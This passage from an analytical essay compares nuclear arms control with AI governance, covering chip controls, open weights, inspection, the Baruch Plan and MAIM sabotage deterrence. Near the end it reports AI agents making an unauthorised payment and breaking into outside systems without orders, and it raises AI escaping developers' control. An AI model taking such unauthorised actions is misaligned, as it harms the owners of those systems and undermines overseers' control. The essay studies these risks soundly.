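He is less convincing about the future. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could let a small crew in a bunker order a launch if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Perimeter kept people involved, but it shows that fear of a surprise attack can make leaders delegate the decision to launch. Leaders might also see an advantage in automation. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and a threat is more credible if the enemy believes that nobody will call it off.

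Singer also describes a King's College London study in which language models playing national leaders used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. He thinks the study examines a choice that no real leader would give to a machine. The study may also exaggerate the models' aggression. A critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that the study added random accidents to the games once they approached nuclear use, and that every accident made the crisis worse.

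Singer believes that AI is making nuclear war more likely. He thinks it feeds an arms race in which each side fears falling permanently behind, and that false images and unreliable analysis make leaders more likely to misjudge one another. He also says that AI-enabled control systems help hypersonic missiles manoeuvre around defences, so a target country may detect them only minutes before they arrive. He estimates that this could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The Pershing II missiles of the 1980s already needed only about ten minutes to reach their targets, but more hypersonic missiles would make such short warnings more common.

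Singer therefore agrees with Slovic and Lin more than their titles suggest. All three expect people, influenced by machines, to make the fatal decision. They differ mainly over what to do. Singer calls promises to keep AI away from nuclear weapons purely symbolic and would rather limit hypersonic missiles, while Chatham House would extend the agreement between Biden and Xi to every nuclear-armed state. Angry Planet reports that a group of Nobel laureates issued a declaration asking for strong human control over nuclear command and more time to check whether information is reliable. The extra time may matter more, because a president with full control but only eight minutes to decide could still order a launch in response to a false report stated with confidence.

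## How AI compares as something to control

Tighter human control and more time to decide would make nuclear weapons safer. Governments have also limited nuclear danger by guarding uranium and plutonium, inspecting one another's sites, agreeing on which countries could have the bomb, and threatening to retaliate. Many proposals for AI copy these methods. A common proposal is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

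In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the peace researcher Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most researchers who discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, because software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster than an agency can respond. Those who study national safety rules are more hopeful. Some want developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set level, as nuclear regulators already require.

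Hatz defends comparing AI with nuclear weapons against the common objection that the two are too different, arguing that it is useful to learn that a nuclear method would fail for AI, and why. Nuclear history also provides concepts such as deterrence, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. These are good reasons to do the research, but governments also need methods that work.

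### Uranium and chips

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, and weapon-makers usually raise that share to around 90 percent. Enriching uranium takes a specialised plant, and making plutonium takes a reactor. How a bomb works is public knowledge, but few can get the material, so inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of sites.

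The nearest AI equivalent to enriched uranium is the advanced chip. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of chips in large data centres. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, because they are physical objects and few companies make them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments treat advanced chips much like enriched uranium. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) concludes that a nuclear-style system may suit AI that is seriously dangerous, expensive to acquire, and dependent on physical assets that others can monitor.

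AI may not stay expensive enough to meet Vermeer's second condition. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but the number of chips needed for a given ability falls as programmers find better methods. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. It would take about 3,100 chips after five years and about 100 after ten, which a small company could afford. The largest developers would use the better methods too, and would stay ahead because they have more chips. Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a gap between developers than at permanently preventing the spread of a particular ability.

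### Copying

Every warhead needs its own uranium or plutonium, so a stolen design is not enough to make a bomb. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A copy works as well as the original. Running it still takes chips, but far fewer than training it did. Sastry and colleagues accept that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

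Some companies publish their models' weights, and the best of these open-weight models are only months behind the strongest closed ones. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nobody can recall its weights now that people have downloaded them. By comparison, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Keeping a capable model private can give people a few months to prepare for what it can do, but that is much weaker control than keeping uranium from a country for decades.

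Ideas are also hard to keep secret. Hatz cites work by Toby Ord on Soviet spying inside the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even with security like that at Los Alamos, rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader. A company that put off safety research until it had a secure lead would therefore have very little time to do it.

### Civilian benefits

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. This makes it possible to offer countries nuclear electricity without giving them weapons material, though a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. In 1946 American experts believed they could "denature" uranium so that it would work in a reactor but never in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically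 possible.

Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent. The score probably fell so little because finding a flaw in software takes many of the same skills as writing software.

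Countries also give up more when they restrain a technology that is already useful. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear energy had no clear economic value in the 1940s, whereas AI is already a major economic technology. A country that gave up enrichment in 1946 would have lost a hope of cheap electricity, while one that shut its AI data centres today would disrupt businesses that depend on them.

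Military incentives also differ. Once a country has a secure ability to retaliate, extra warheads add little, which makes it easier to agree on a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point of diminishing returns for AI. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI grows continuously. If they are right, governments have no obvious threshold to stop others from crossing, but a country that falls slightly behind also has less reason to panic.

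### Companies and their governments

Governments built and owned the first nuclear weapons, but private companies are developing the most capable AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) warns that companies competing for the lead may give too little weight to national interests. But a government can give orders to a company within its borders, which it cannot do to a rival state.

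The United States did so in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. A presidential order that month had described a voluntary framework for testing models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice.

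The episode shows that a government can cut off access to a leading model without a new law. It is weaker evidence that governments can control development, since withdrawing a model does not destroy its weights or prevent the company from training the next one. The order also depended on Anthropic having kept the weights private. A similar order would have achieved little against Kimi K3.1 Pro after Moonshot published that model's weights on 4 November.

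A second test concerned knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data. In early December 2026, the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December, announced no pause. In it, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

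Leo Szilard faced a similar problem before the bomb existed, when he urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret. Hatz reports the AI researcher Katja Grace's finding that Szilard's success was limited or ambiguous at best. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wrote in December 2026 that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If open-weight models soon find the same weaknesses, secrecy will mainly have given people time to replace vulnerable systems, which could still prevent a great deal of harm.

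### Inspection

Nuclear inspectors can often settle a question with a physical measurement. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz describe. An inspector in a data centre can count chips, but the same chips can run a customer-service program or train a system that designs weapons. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept about what a model might do.

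Inspection might still work if agreements covered what inspectors can see. Hatz cites a study of nuclear verification by Mauricio Baker (2023), who argues that AI could become about as manageable as the nuclear cases that succeeded. Governments would have to focus on chips and develop the technical methods and institutions early. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

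*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple game between two countries to show why checking matters. Each country can hold back or race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. Taking the dangers of racing into account, the paper gives each country 3 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

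Suppose the rival races with probability *r* if a country races, and with probability *h* if the country holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2*r* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*h*, so holding back is better only if *h* is less than two-thirds of *r*. If racing would make the rival 90 percent likely to race, holding back would have to bring that below 60 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against giving weight to the exact scores, but the example shows that restraint is worthwhile only if it makes the rival less likely to race. Letting the rival verify the restraint would make that more likely, as would penalties for cheating.

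Where inspection is impossible, countries can start with smaller steps. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for AI arms control and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits. Countries might also share safety technology. Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, as described by Hatz, found that sharing complex technology requires a lot of trust because each side may reveal secrets. Sharing any AI equivalent of the coded locks on nuclear weapons would raise the same problem.

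### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control nuclear weapons came first. In March 1946 a group of American experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, decided that inspection alone would not be enough and proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

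Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the official American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it much tougher. He removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything important.

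The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it refused. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission on atomic energy voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) notes that the commission ended in 1952 and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957.

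Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Any handover in stages also favours one side at first, and inspections thorough enough to reassure one country may expose the other's secrets or reveal where to attack it. An AI agreement would face both problems. A country with fewer chips would worry about locking in its rival's lead, and a company would worry that inspectors could learn its methods.

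Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose RAND study Hatz summarises, think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They conclude from this that rivals will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. That is a serious problem for Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which member countries would regulate their own AI, share its benefits, and restrict chip supplies to non-members. Non-members might reasonably see the offer as a way to keep them behind.

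Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in this history. The only country with atomic bombs officially proposed to give them up, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. Hiroshima and the war had changed what politicians would consider. AI has had no comparable shock, and relying on one would be dangerous because the first disaster might be too large to learn from.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

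By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union, though still enemies, had become tacit partners in a more modest aim, which was to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by Robert McNamara that eight more countries might have them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only four of the eight ever built any. Serious negotiations in 1965 led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

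Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this treaty became possible because each superpower could by then destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear states small. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in collective restraint.

The treaty helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, but the countries that already had them kept building more. A similar AI agreement might keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and small states while the leading developers kept competing to build more capable ones. That would help if the main danger is misuse by many people, but not if it is a leading developer losing control of its most capable system.

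### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues, including former Google head Eric Schmidt, propose to restrain the leaders by threat. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks), rivals would sabotage the project, fearing that the state would either succeed or lose control of the AI. The rivals could begin with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. If every state expected this, none would try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

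| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards superintelligence |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the target loses | Its cities | A training run or a data centre |
| What each side must detect | Missiles and explosions | The state of a secret research project |

MAIM is closer in timing to a preventive strike than to retaliation. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 because they feared what Iran might build. The strikes did not resolve the dispute for long, since the United States was at war with Iran again in 2026.

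A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but progress in AI is gradual and partly hidden. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that MAIM assumes rivals can notice a dangerous level of ability and stop a project before it goes further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes the most advanced system is inside. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, fear a confrontation worse than the Cuban missile crisis, with far less clarity about the rules. A forum post, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM never reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

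Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage would only postpone the danger, because algorithms could keep improving after a data centre was destroyed and would eventually make such large centres unnecessary. Better security could also block the milder kinds of sabotage, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. MAIM works only if governments already believe that their rivals would act on it.

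Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think states will probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the practical task is to make those threats more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states could do this by deliberately increasing their ability to see and sabotage each other's projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

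This reply is persuasive about the threats but less so about stability. A state that could see its rival's projects clearly enough to avoid attacking by mistake could also check whether the rival was keeping a treaty. MAIM therefore depends on solving much of the inspection problem it might seem to avoid. It may be most useful for gaining time to reach an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject MAIM for that purpose, since an uncontrolled race could also end in nuclear war.

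### Accidents and systems that nobody controls

Deterrence works on people who can decide not to act. It had no effect on the bomb that fell at Goldsboro. An AI system that had already escaped its developers' control would have no cities to lose, so deterrence would have no direct effect on it either.

MAIM could still prevent such an accident indirectly, because the threat of sabotage applies earlier, when a government decides whether to let a project continue. But this works only if the government knows how dangerous the project is, and even the developer may not have noticed the danger. OpenAI took more than two months to discover that its model had made an unauthorised cryptocurrency payment.

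MAIM could also make accidents more dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems, although no government had ordered them to. If an agent did the same to a Chinese AI laboratory during a crisis, Chinese officials might mistake it for the first step in an American sabotage campaign. Military planners once worried that an accidental nuclear explosion could be misread in the same way.

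Nuclear safety engineering is a better guide than deterrence to dealing with AI accidents. Hatz describes proposals for independent inspectors, insurance against catastrophic losses, and rules specifying which incidents a company must report. These would help whether or not rival countries cooperated. They could also backfire. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues (2022) modeled technology races and found that spending on safety can increase the total risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. American weapons engineers had a numerical safety target and could test switches and explosives against it. AI developers could adopt a similar target, but they do not yet have tests to show whether a new model meets it.
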